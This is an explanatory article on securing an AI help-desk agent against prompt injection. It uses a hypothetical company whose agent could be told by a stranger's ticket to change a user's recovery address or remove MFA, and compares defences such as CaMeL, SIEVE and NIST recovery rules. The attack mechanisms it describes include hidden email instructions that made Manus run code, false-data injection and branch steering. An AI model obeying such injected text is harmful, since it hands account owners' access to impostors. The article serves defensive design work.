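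It is difficult to show that a defence withstands adaptive attacks, because an attack that fails may simply have been a poor one. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method, tests its defended models against PISmith, a program that improves its payloads by learning from the ones that work. In most set-ups, none of PISmith's attempts earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves this test out of its robustness results and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

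Two other methods aim specifically at adaptive attacks. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The trained attacker can produce harmful payloads, so its developers want safeguards on any release. *SecOPD* (2026) warns that no defence gives complete protection and recommends giving agents only the tools they need.

One defence that did hold was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine arrangements of defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, and an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all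 their secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all of its secrets.

That filter doesn't make the model harder to fool. Its task was also simpler than Alder's, because the operator knows its own secrets and can have code look for them, whereas code can't recognise a wrongful change of address from the tool call alone.

Attackers are likely to improve as well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, finds that stronger models write more complex attacks. It concludes that prompt injection is far from solved, even though models score almost perfectly on some benchmarks.

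### Warnings that arrive too late

A detector can correctly identify an attack and still fail to prevent it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how security researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions to Manus, an AI agent that can connect to its user's Gmail account. Manus started to follow the instructions, but a safety mechanism detected the danger, stopped it and alerted the user.

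The researchers then tried to disguise the instructions, and eventually put a small piece of code into an email in an obscure notation. Manus decoded the text, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran the code on its server. Manus then warned the user that the email was suspicious. The test code was harmless, and Salt Labs says the flaw can no longer be exploited.

The warning about the second email was correct, but it came after the code had run. At Alder, a warning that late would reach the help-desk worker after the agent had changed Priya's recovery address and perhaps sent a reset link to the stranger. To prevent this, Alder's software would have to hold each dangerous tool call until the detector returned a result, and block the call if no result came.

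## Defences that restrict what untrusted text can influence

Even a detector that is fast enough will miss some attacks. Alder's managers could therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow a payload's instructions, and limit what it can do when that happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, but think that an agent with a narrow job can.

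Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker who could write to memory could sometimes get the machine to run what he wrote. Modern operating systems let a program either write to an area of memory or run code from it, but not both. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats prompt filtering as an attempt at the same protection, but concludes that filtering isn't a robust boundary. The paper recommends labelling untrusted data with its source and having software outside the model check every tool call.

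### Two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design of this kind, which splits the agent into two models. The privileged model takes requests from trusted people and can use tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a help-desk worker at Alder asks for a summary of the latest ticket:

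1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the ticket and store it under the name TICKET.
2. It asks for a summary of TICKET. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as SUMMARY.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show SUMMARY to the worker.

The privileged model receives only the two names. A payload in the ticket may manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can only write text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also shows formally that an injection can't add a tool call when the plan is fixed. It can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

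Willison allows the privileged model to see an answer if software can check that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. Alder would need this exception, because its agent can't choose how to handle a ticket without knowing its type. The plan would then have branches, such as sending a link for a forgotten password and changing the address for a lost mailbox. The stranger could get the address changed without adding a call to the plan, as long as his ticket was classified as a lost mailbox. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". The paper is about agents that operate a computer's screen, but a ticket queue with branches has the same weakness.

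Willison calls his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats whatever the user types as trustworthy, so a worker who pasted a ticket into his request would defeat it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another flaw, which Willison admits he had missed (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has put malicious instructions in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out every step of the plan as intended but sends the document to the wrong person.

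### CaMeL

The researchers' remedy was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Willison explains, it works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has read no untrusted text at this point.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools.
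3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and passes the labels on to anything computed from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a policy for that tool. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose the stranger's ticket, number 4417, openly asks for a new recovery address on Priya's account, and a worker tells the agent to process the change. The program might look like this:

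```python
ticket  = read_ticket(4417)
name    = quarantined_model("Whose account is this about?", ticket)
address = quarantined_model("What is the new address?", ticket)
account = find_account(name)
change_recovery_address(account, address)
```

If the program computes a value $v$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the sources on its label are

$$L(v) = L(x_1) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n)$$

The address therefore carries the label "ticket". Alder's policy for the last line could be

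$$\text{allow the change} \iff \text{ticket} \notin L(\text{address})$$

and the interpreter would refuse the call. It makes no difference how the stranger worded his ticket or whether he fooled the quarantined model, because the label depends only on where the text came from. A detector has to recognise each new payload. This is why Willison, who considers 99% a failing grade in application security, thinks CaMeL more promising than the earlier proposals he had seen.

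The tracking-page attack would fail even sooner. If the worker asks the agent to look into a website fault, the program contains no call that changes an address. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests, the attack needed a call or a file that the plan would never include. Planning before reading generally stops these attacks without any labels, which makes the other 47 pairs the harder test. A high overall score may therefore have little to do with the labels.

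Planning first failed for one task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, so the file's author could choose which ones to use. Garby and colleagues saw two attacks succeed this way with the policies off. "Deal with the next ticket" is a very similar request, so Alder would do better to have its developers write a fixed program for each type of ticket.

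Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them current, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. That is a heavy burden for a personal assistant with hundreds of possible tasks. Alder has only five tools:

| Tool | Possible policy |
|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Always allow |
| Find an account | Always allow |
| Send a reset link | Allow, because the link can go only to the address on file |
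| Change the recovery address | Allow only if the new address comes from outside the ticket |
| Remove MFA | Allow only after a separate system has confirmed who is asking |

### Lost labels

The protection depends on the software never losing a label. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with attacks that supplied false data instead of instructions. The agent kept working on the user's task but mistook the attacker's text for facts from a trusted tool, such as the name of a message's sender. A ticket that appeared to come from Alder's head of IT would be comparable.

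The attacked agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 0.2% of ordinary instruction attacks and 49.1% of false-data attacks succeeded. Using CaMeL's two models without its labels reduced the success rate of false-data attacks to 25.0%. Turning the labels on reduced it only to 23.1%, because CaMeL's code dropped the label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result. The address in Alder's program gets its label in that step, and without the label the interpreter would have allowed the stranger's change.

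Choi and colleagues reported this bug to CaMeL's developers. A strict setting, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's choices, stopped all 108 false-data attacks.

Garby and colleagues also found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. A second gap is that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a public variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" unless a customer's balance is high. If the variable is still "yes" afterwards, anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high. CaMeL still labels the variable public because it updates labels only on the branch that runs. The second gap matters more for data theft than for account recovery, but the first could affect Alder directly, for example if its program put the new address into a sentence before using it.

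The three researchers built a rival system, RANDORI, on a small programming language. They verified with a proof-checking program that the language's labels track every flow of data, within stated limits. Their rival system gives them an interest in finding fault with CaMeL, but Choi and colleagues had independently found a bug of the same kind.

Labels can also disappear if one agent passes another a plain summary, as Alder's sorting agent might. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents and adds restrictions on what the agents send each other.

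### The owner and the thief

Now suppose Priya really has lost her old mailbox. Her new address also arrives in a ticket:

$$L(\text{Priya's new address}) = L(\text{the stranger's address}) = \{\text{ticket}\}$$

A policy that depends only on labels has to treat the two addresses alike. If Alder refuses both, Priya stays locked out, and if it accepts both, the stranger takes her account.

Labels do even less to protect the call that removes MFA, because its only argument is Priya's account, which the stranger would name correctly. Fixing the order of the calls in advance doesn't help either, since the stranger needs the same calls as a locked-out owner.

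RANDORI has this limit too. In tests across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with the same pair of task and attack. The user asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation also left this case unsolved and treated it as outside the threats that CaMeL addresses.

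RANDORI can handle such tasks only because of endorsement. Before the agent reads any outside data, the planning model may declare that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular purpose. With endorsement off, RANDORI blocked the attack on the text file but also couldn't do the task when there was no attack. If Alder endorsed addresses from tickets, the endorsement would cover the stranger's address as well as Priya's.

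Even once Alder knows that it is dealing with Priya, the restriction could stop the attack in which she forwards an email thread containing the attacker's address. If Alder's software can separate her own words from the thread, the program can give the quarantined model only her words, so the attacker's address is never part of the model's input. If the model reads the whole ticket, its answer carries both labels, and the policy has no record of which passage the address came from.

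Alder could also take the new address from a source other than the ticket, such as personnel records containing a personal address that Priya gave when she was hired. The policy would allow that change. But Alder would need to have such a record and protect it as carefully as the account.

OpenAI's August guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), gives similar advice. It points out that a valid credential may give its holder access to a system without establishing which actions the holder is allowed to take. It also advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, which the label "ticket" doesn't show.

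### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate example among six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. All six limit untrusted text, but in different places.

| Design | What untrusted text can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause an action that isn't on the list | Cause the wrong action on the list |
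| Plan, then execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading outside data | Add a call | Change the arguments |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed format | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Two models | Reach the model that has tools | Falsify the values that model uses |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the program | Change the values in it, unless labels and policies prevent this |
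| Context minimisation: the software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request | Influence later steps directly | Influence the first request |

Several of these guarantees assume that the person giving the instructions is honest. A fixed plan offers no protection if the attacker writes the request from which the model makes the plan. Anyone who chats directly with a support agent writes that request, as the Instagram attackers did.

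For a shop's customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. One of their sample actions directs a customer to the settings page to change a password, which is safe but useless to someone who can't log in. They propose asking for the customer's credentials or limiting each session to one customer's data to stop the chatbot from returning another customer's order, but both remedies require the login that a locked-out customer has lost.

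Alder could still use an action selector with two actions: send a reset link to the address on file, or pass the ticket to a person. The worst a successful injection could then do by itself is send Priya a link she didn't request or waste a worker's time. The agent could no longer help with lost phones and mailboxes, but Alder could check this design's guarantee more easily than those of the other five designs.

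### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for any agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three in one session shouldn't act autonomously. Meta requires at least supervision, by a person who approves actions or by "another reliable means of validation". The count starts again in a new session with a fresh context.

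Alder's agent has all three, so its managers would have to remove one or supervise it.

| Property removed | What Alder would change | What Alder would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent handles tickets only from employees who have logged in | Help for anyone who is locked out |
| Sensitive access | The agent has no recovery tools and can't read account details | Automatic resets |
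| Changes and outside communication | The agent prepares each change and a worker carries it out | Most of the time that the agent saves |

The rule is easy to apply, but Meta gives no test results for it. Meta warns that a supervisor may confirm a request blindly, and that the rule doesn't address other problems, such as excessive privileges. It also expects that some useful agents won't fit the rule, such as those that run in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive.

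Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025. About five months later, it gave all Instagram and Facebook accounts a support assistant that apparently had all three properties. Under the rule, the email address check that failed in the Instagram takeovers might count as a reliable means of validation. By following the rule, Meta's engineers would have known where they needed a check, but they would still have had to test whether it worked.

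### SIEVE

Strict policies block a lot of legitimate work. Liang and colleagues designed SIEVE to block less of it by applying fixed rules only where the evidence is clear. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls. For each argument, the graph records whether the value should come from the request, a particular field in an earlier result, or somewhere in a passage of free text.

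When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the graph. If the tool is the expected one and every argument matches, the call runs. If something doesn't match or the code can't resolve it, SIEVE computes a score:

$$S = 0.1\,S_{\text{sem}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{causal}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{prov}} + 0.1\,(1 - S_{\text{risk}})$$

$S_{\text{sem}}$ measures how closely the agent's justification resembles the user's request. $S_{\text{causal}}$ is a language model's rating of whether the user's task needs the action. $S_{\text{prov}}$ rates the reliability of the source, and $S_{\text{risk}}$ is a fixed rating of the tool's danger. SIEVE approves the call at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between.

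At Alder, a new address in a ticket is free text, so the code can't resolve it and the score decides. If a worker has asked the agent to process the ticket, the task does need the change, whoever wrote the ticket. Suppose $S_{\text{causal}}$ is 1, $S_{\text{sem}}$ is 0.9, $S_{\text{prov}}$ is only 0.3 and the tool has the highest danger rating of 1. The total is

$$0.09 + 0.7 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.82$$

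and SIEVE approves the stranger's change. These scores are invented, but the weights are those that Liang and colleagues used. The danger rating can move the total by at most 0.1, so it can't force SIEVE to ask a person before the most dangerous calls. Alder would have to add that rule separately.

Asking the user to approve an action doesn't always help either. In the ticket queue, the user is a help-desk worker who can look into the request, but in a chat like Meta's, the user would be the attacker and would approve it.

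On AgentLure, a benchmark in which agents must take details of their task from outside content, SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94%. Liang and colleagues then gave an attacking model SIEVE's scoring rules and had it rewrite each payload once, which raised the rate to 7.5%. A single rewrite is a mild test compared with the repeated attempts that broke the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

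Liang and colleagues inspected all 19 attacks that make up the 5.94%. In each, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an email, calendar event or similar source, and the attacker had replaced the whole description. Nothing the agent could see revealed the original description. The researchers conclude that SIEVE would need an "external trust anchor", meaning independent evidence of the genuine content. An impostor's ticket is even harder to defend against, because the impostor wrote all of it and no genuine version exists.

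### The cost in completed tasks

Choi et al., Garby et al. and Liang et al. each measured how many tasks an agent completed when nobody attacked it. In the table, the false-data and banking results are for agents running on GPT-5.2.

| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| False data | Progent, which applies policies to tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
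| False data | CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |
| Banking | CaMeL, policies off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Banking | CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Banking | RANDORI | 2 of 432 | 75% |
| AgentLure | None | 33.1% | 100% |
| AgentLure | IPIGuard, which fixes the graph of tool calls in advance | 2.81% | 42.5% |
| AgentLure | SIEVE | 5.94% | 97.5% |

Attack rates can be compared only within a test, because each test uses different attacks. The banking completion rates come from 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margin of error for CaMeL with its policies on is about 27 percentage points. But Choi and colleagues found almost the same completion rate for the strict setting on 96 tasks, so the drop in completed tasks is probably real.

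*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences on newly generated cases. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the best result in the test, but its utility score was 27.5%. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks through and scored 90% for utility. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be two attacks. A company with little to lose from one bad tool call might reasonably prefer PromptArmor, but Alder could lose an administrator's account through one wrongful reset.

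Many of the tasks that fail under these policies require actions the policies forbid. The developers of TypeGuard, a similar system, found that completed tasks in a workplace-chat test fell from 15 of 21 to 8 when they turned the policies on. Garby and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Examples include paying a bill from a file and changing a recovery address from a ticket.

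Some of the drawbacks come from planning. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before it has seen one, so it needs the format in advance. Other agents don't, because their models read the result first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* got reasonable completion rates only after adding a description of every tool's output, which developers need to write just once. Defences that supervise an agent's actions also require more computation, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) measured increases of up to three times. It found these defences robust when an attack crossed an explicit boundary, but weak when the attack worked through the agent's reasoning about its context.

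Alder could avoid much of the planning overhead because it has only five tools, with known outputs, and a few common types of ticket, so its developers could write and test the programs by hand. An employee who had only forgotten a password probably wouldn't notice a difference. The policies would still stop every ticket that asks to change an address or remove MFA, unless the agent had evidence from outside the ticket. If 2,000 of Alder's 5,000 recovery tickets a year asked for one of those changes, the agent could finish the other 3,000 by itself.

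## Checks inside the recovery process

About 2,000 of Alder Freight's tickets each year are requests to set a new recovery address or remove MFA, and the agent can't decide whether to approve them from the ticket alone. The recovery process can collect the missing evidence itself. Ordinary software can do most of this work, and its checks give the same result even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

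### Sending links only to the address on file

Meta's tool accepted an email address from the user and relied on a comparison to reject wrong addresses, but the comparison failed. Alder's tool for sending a reset link takes only an account, and the software looks up the address. Because the model can't supply a stranger's address, the tool doesn't need a comparison that could fail.

If a form has to ask for an address, the function that sends the link should compare that address with the one on the account, so that every request is checked. Meta traced its bug to a separate code path. Testers can try every route with an address that doesn't match, and none should produce a link.

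If Priya has lost her old mailbox, she needs another way to show that the account is hers.

### Confirmation through a channel already on the account

Before the request arrived, Alder may have linked Priya's account to other ways of verifying her, such as a phone number, a second email address or a recovery code that she printed. The software can send a new code to the phone or email address, or ask for the printed one, and have the requester enter it on a page that the agent can neither read nor fill in. A stranger who can only submit a ticket can't do this, however persuasive the ticket is.

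A contact channel that changed recently shouldn't count for confirming account changes. Otherwise, a stranger who got the phone number replaced on Monday could use it to confirm a new email address on Tuesday.

Asking Priya to tap "approve" on her phone would be weaker than asking for a code. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* rules out a login method in which the user compares two codes and then approves, because attackers had sent people repeated requests until somebody approved one to make them stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer a code between the device and the login page.

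A stranger can start a recovery, phone Priya pretending to be the help desk, and ask her to read the code aloud. The message containing the code should therefore state what the code will do and that nobody at Alder will ask for it.

### A waiting period with notice to the owner

If the evidence is weak, the software can hold a change for a few days and notify every address on file, including the one it is about to replace. Suppose Priya has two addresses on file and a 90% chance of reading a message at each within three days. If those chances are independent, she has a 1% chance of missing both messages. If the stranger already controls one of the mailboxes, that rises to 10%.

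The software should write and send the notice, because a payload could make the agent leave it out. An objection should send the case to a person rather than cancel the request automatically, because whoever now has Priya's old mailbox could use an objection to block her genuine recovery.

### The requester's authority

Alder's agent uses a general account that can change any employee's settings. Google's Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated workflows, gives each workflow its own credential. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, explains that the credential carries only the owner's permissions that the task needs. For example, a workflow that sends email can use Gmail but not the owner's files.

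That limits the damage from an injection, but not enough for account recovery, because reset links arrive in the mailbox. At a help desk, the agent should also act with the authority of the ticket's author, not that of the worker who told it to clear the queue. Otherwise, instructions in a stranger's ticket run with the worker's privileges, as in the attack on ServiceNow.

Someone who writes to support because they are locked out has hardly any authority over the account. The agent can start a recovery for them, as any visitor to the login page can. If they then prove that the account is theirs, the software can issue a permission that covers only that account and expires within the hour, much like the capability in Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy". The owner uses this permission to enter the new address themselves.

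The agent then doesn't need a tool for removing MFA. It can have one that opens a request and records the account and the ticket number. The tool should have no field for free text or for stating that somebody has checked the employee's identity, because a payload could make the agent fill in either one.

Alder might still let the agent suspend a lost phone, so that a thief can't use it as a second proof. The login page must still require a second proof afterward, or the suspension would amount to removing MFA. A stranger could abuse the tool to lock Priya out, but not to get into her account.

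### Limits, logs and rollback

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If Alder allows ten guesses per account, a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting into any one account. If he makes ten guesses on each of 10,000 accounts, his chance of getting into at least one is about 10%, so Alder also needs a limit on guesses across all accounts. Requesting a new code shouldn't give him more guesses, and NIST applies this rule to login codes.

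Recovery requests also need rate limits. Alder's 2,000 requests a year average about eight per working day, so 30 in one night would be a good reason to hold them all for a person to review. Refusing them outright would let an attacker use up the quota and keep real employees locked out.

For each change, the log should record the ticket, the tool call, the evidence of identity, the approver and the person whose authority the software used. The software should save the previous settings so that one command can restore the old address, cancel outstanding links and end open sessions.

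That command must not accept a new address from whoever reports the theft, because a stranger could claim that Priya's account was stolen from him. NIST requires organisations to protect their procedures for complaints and corrections against this sort of identity fraud.

### What NIST requires

The volume of NIST's guidelines that covers login and recovery is SP 800-63B-4. NIST writes these guidelines for US government services, so Alder can choose whether to follow them. For an account that can use two proofs at login but not the strongest hardware-based kind, a level called AAL2, Temoshok and colleagues require the user to do one of the following:

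- present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, out of a saved code, a code sent to a recovery address and a code sent to a trusted associate
- present one such code and log in with a single proof that still works, such as the password
- repeat the identity check, if the service made one when the account was new

Codes sent to two of Priya's email addresses wouldn't be enough, because both would come by the same method. But a stranger who has bought her password and can read her mailbox would satisfy the second option. The rules are a minimum, and Alder could reasonably ask for more before it restores an administrator's account. At the highest level of login and identity checking, NIST requires a match with a biometric, such as a fingerprint, that the service recorded in person.

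A service must also send a code to any new recovery address before adding it to the account. This catches mistyped addresses, but the Instagram attackers passed this kind of check.

| Control | NIST's position |
|---|---|
| Link or code goes to an address on file | Required when a service recovers accounts by sending codes |
| Confirmation through existing channels | Required, with the combinations above for AAL2 |
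| Waiting period | Mentioned as a possibility, not required |
| Notice to the owner | Required after every recovery, to all notification addresses except most postal ones |
| Requester's authority | No rule for AI agents, but adding a new means of login normally requires the user to log in |
| No tool for removing MFA | No rule about tools |
| Limits on rate | Required for wrong guesses at codes |
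| Logs | Date and time of important changes required, network address and device recommended |
| Rollback | Notices must explain how to dispute a change, and the service must promptly disable compromised means of login |
| Approval by a person | Allowed as the service's own recovery method, after a documented risk analysis |

The required notice comes after a recovery, so by itself it only helps Priya discover a theft. Alder would have to add the waiting period to give her time to prevent one. The rules also allow codes to stay valid long enough to help an attacker, up to 10 minutes for a code sent by text message and 24 hours for one sent by email.

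### What an approver needs to see

If Priya has lost both her phone and her mailbox, the software may have no evidence to check, and a person has to decide. How well they decide depends partly on what their screen shows them.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers, each using one of four screens, to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set. In one case, the user had said that an auditor could receive only summary totals. The agent had filled a file with raw invoice rows, and several steps later it asked to send the auditor that file, which had an ordinary name.

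| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

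Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last arrangement may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no difference from the log. The study was small and exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions.

All the facts on these screens came from software that recorded what the agent did, never from the agent's description of it. Alder could build its own screen the same way:

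| Line on the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Replace the recovery address on Priya's account, with the old and new addresses in full |
| Who asked | Unknown person, through the web form, not logged in |
| Evidence | None: no reply from the phone or the mailbox on file |
| Consequence | All later reset links will go to an address that Alder first saw today |
| Can Alder undo it? | The address, yes; copied files, no |
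| Original ticket | Full text, marked as unverified |

The line about undoing the change follows a recommendation by Hossain and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests for permission. The paper also recommends showing when evidence is missing and tying the approval to the exact details on the screen. If the address changed after the worker approved it, the software would have to ask again.

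This screen should not show a summary by the agent, because a payload may have falsified it and people are poor at noticing this. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed a deception, and technical experts were often more susceptible. The tasks didn't prime anyone to expect a security test, so they were fairly close to ordinary help desk work.

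### Approval by habit

An approval screen helps only if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts. Anthropic therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

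Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers weren't risking their own work. But other research also finds that frequent prompts wear people down. In 80 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let their agents run every action without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't assume it shows growing trust.

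Rules written in advance don't necessarily help. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Another group first wrote rules for kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so the figures aren't rates of successful attack. For Alder, a rule to "ask a person" would only postpone the decision. A rule that nobody may remove MFA without a certain kind of evidence would settle it in advance, and the approver shouldn't be able to override that rule.

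Alder has an advantage because its workers would see about eight requests a day, not hundreds. It could also present the new address and the removal of MFA as one case. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans their agent proposed but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that people look harder at a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a third option besides approval and refusal, in which the person edits the details first. At Alder, the worker could replace the address in the request with the one in Priya's personnel file.

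Alder would have to test its approvers to find out whether they are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take and how often they refuse, and planting wrong requests that the software blocks before they have any effect. Alder faces only about 10 real attacks a year, so it would learn far more from 50 planted ones.

Approvers also need a way to check a request beyond reading the ticket. An approver who calls Priya on the number in her personnel file gets new evidence, while one who just studies the ticket for longer is mostly guessing.

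### The malicious ticket again

Alder rebuilds its help desk with these controls and gives the agent new tools.

| Old tool | New version |
|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Also returns whether the author was logged in |
| Find an account | Returns a reference number and no personal details |
| Send a reset link | Sends to the address on file, a few times a day at most |
| Change the recovery address | Removed |
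| Remove MFA | Removed |
| Start a recovery (new) | Takes a reference number and sends codes to the channels on file |

The stranger again reports a broken tracking page and includes his instruction to change Priya's recovery address. This time the attack goes as follows:

1. The software records that the author wasn't logged in and gives the agent only a visitor's authority.
2. The model reads the payload and follows it, as before. It finds no tool for changing an address, so it starts a recovery for Priya's account.
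3. The software sends codes to Priya's phone and mailbox, with a warning that someone wants to recover her account.
4. The stranger has no code to enter. He could try to guess one, but the software stops him after a few attempts.
5. The software alerts a worker that a ticket about a website fault has led to a recovery request.
6. The codes expire. Priya's settings are unchanged, and Alder has nothing to undo.

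The payload worked completely on the model, but its only effect on Priya was that she received a puzzling message. The result would have been the same if the stranger had openly claimed to be Priya and asked for a new address.

The attacker's best remaining option is to claim that he has lost access to the phone and the mailbox as well. His request then goes to a human worker, who may make the kind of mistake that Clorox alleges its help desk made.

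The rebuilt process also protects Priya when she forwards an email containing the attacker's address. She proves who she is with a code from her phone and types her new address into the recovery page, so the agent never has to choose an address from the thread.

### Controls against three attacks

The table shows how each control would work by itself against three attacks. In the first, the payload in the ticket tells the agent to change Priya's address. In the second, the stranger requests an ordinary reset in her name, and her browser assistant reads the code or link and passes it to him, much as Comet did in Brave's demonstration. In the third, he claims to be Priya and asks to change the address and remove MFA.

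| Control | Hidden instruction in a ticket | Code read by a browser assistant | Plain unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links go only to the address on file | Stops it | No effect, because that address is correct | Stops it |
| One code through an existing channel | Stops it | No effect if the channel is that mailbox | Stops it |
| Two proofs by different methods | Stops it | Stops it, unless the assistant or the stranger has both | Stops it |
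| Waiting period with notice | Stops it if Priya objects in time | No effect, because an ordinary reset has no wait | Stops it if Priya objects in time |
| Requester's authority | Stops it | No effect, because the assistant has Priya's authority | Stops it |
| No tool for removing MFA | Protects MFA but not the address | Leaves the stranger without the second proof | Protects MFA but not the address |
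| Approval by a person | Stops some attempts | No effect, because nobody approves an ordinary reset | Stops some attempts |
| Limits on rate | Reduce the number of victims | Reduce the number of victims | Reduce the number of victims |
| Logs and rollback | Help repair the damage | Help once Priya reports it | Help repair the damage |
| A model that resists injection | Stops most attempts | Stops most attempts, if it is Priya's assistant | No effect |

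The middle column has the most gaps. A code sent to Priya's mailbox shows only that someone or something can read her mail, though it is meant to show that she is present. NIST requires users to transfer login codes by hand or with a similar aid because this gives more assurance that they are taking part. But a browser assistant can read a code in one tab and type it into another while its user does something else.

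NIST prohibits sending login codes by email but allows it for recovery codes, so a service can follow the guidelines and still rely on the mailbox for part of its proof of identity. The second proof has to be something the assistant can't access. A hardware key or a code printed on paper would work, but a saved code that Priya has emailed to herself would not.

### People who have lost everything

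Stricter proof will lock out some real owners. Under the rules set out by Temoshok and colleagues, an owner who never went through an identity check can't recover her account if she has no recovery code, working recovery address or trusted associate.

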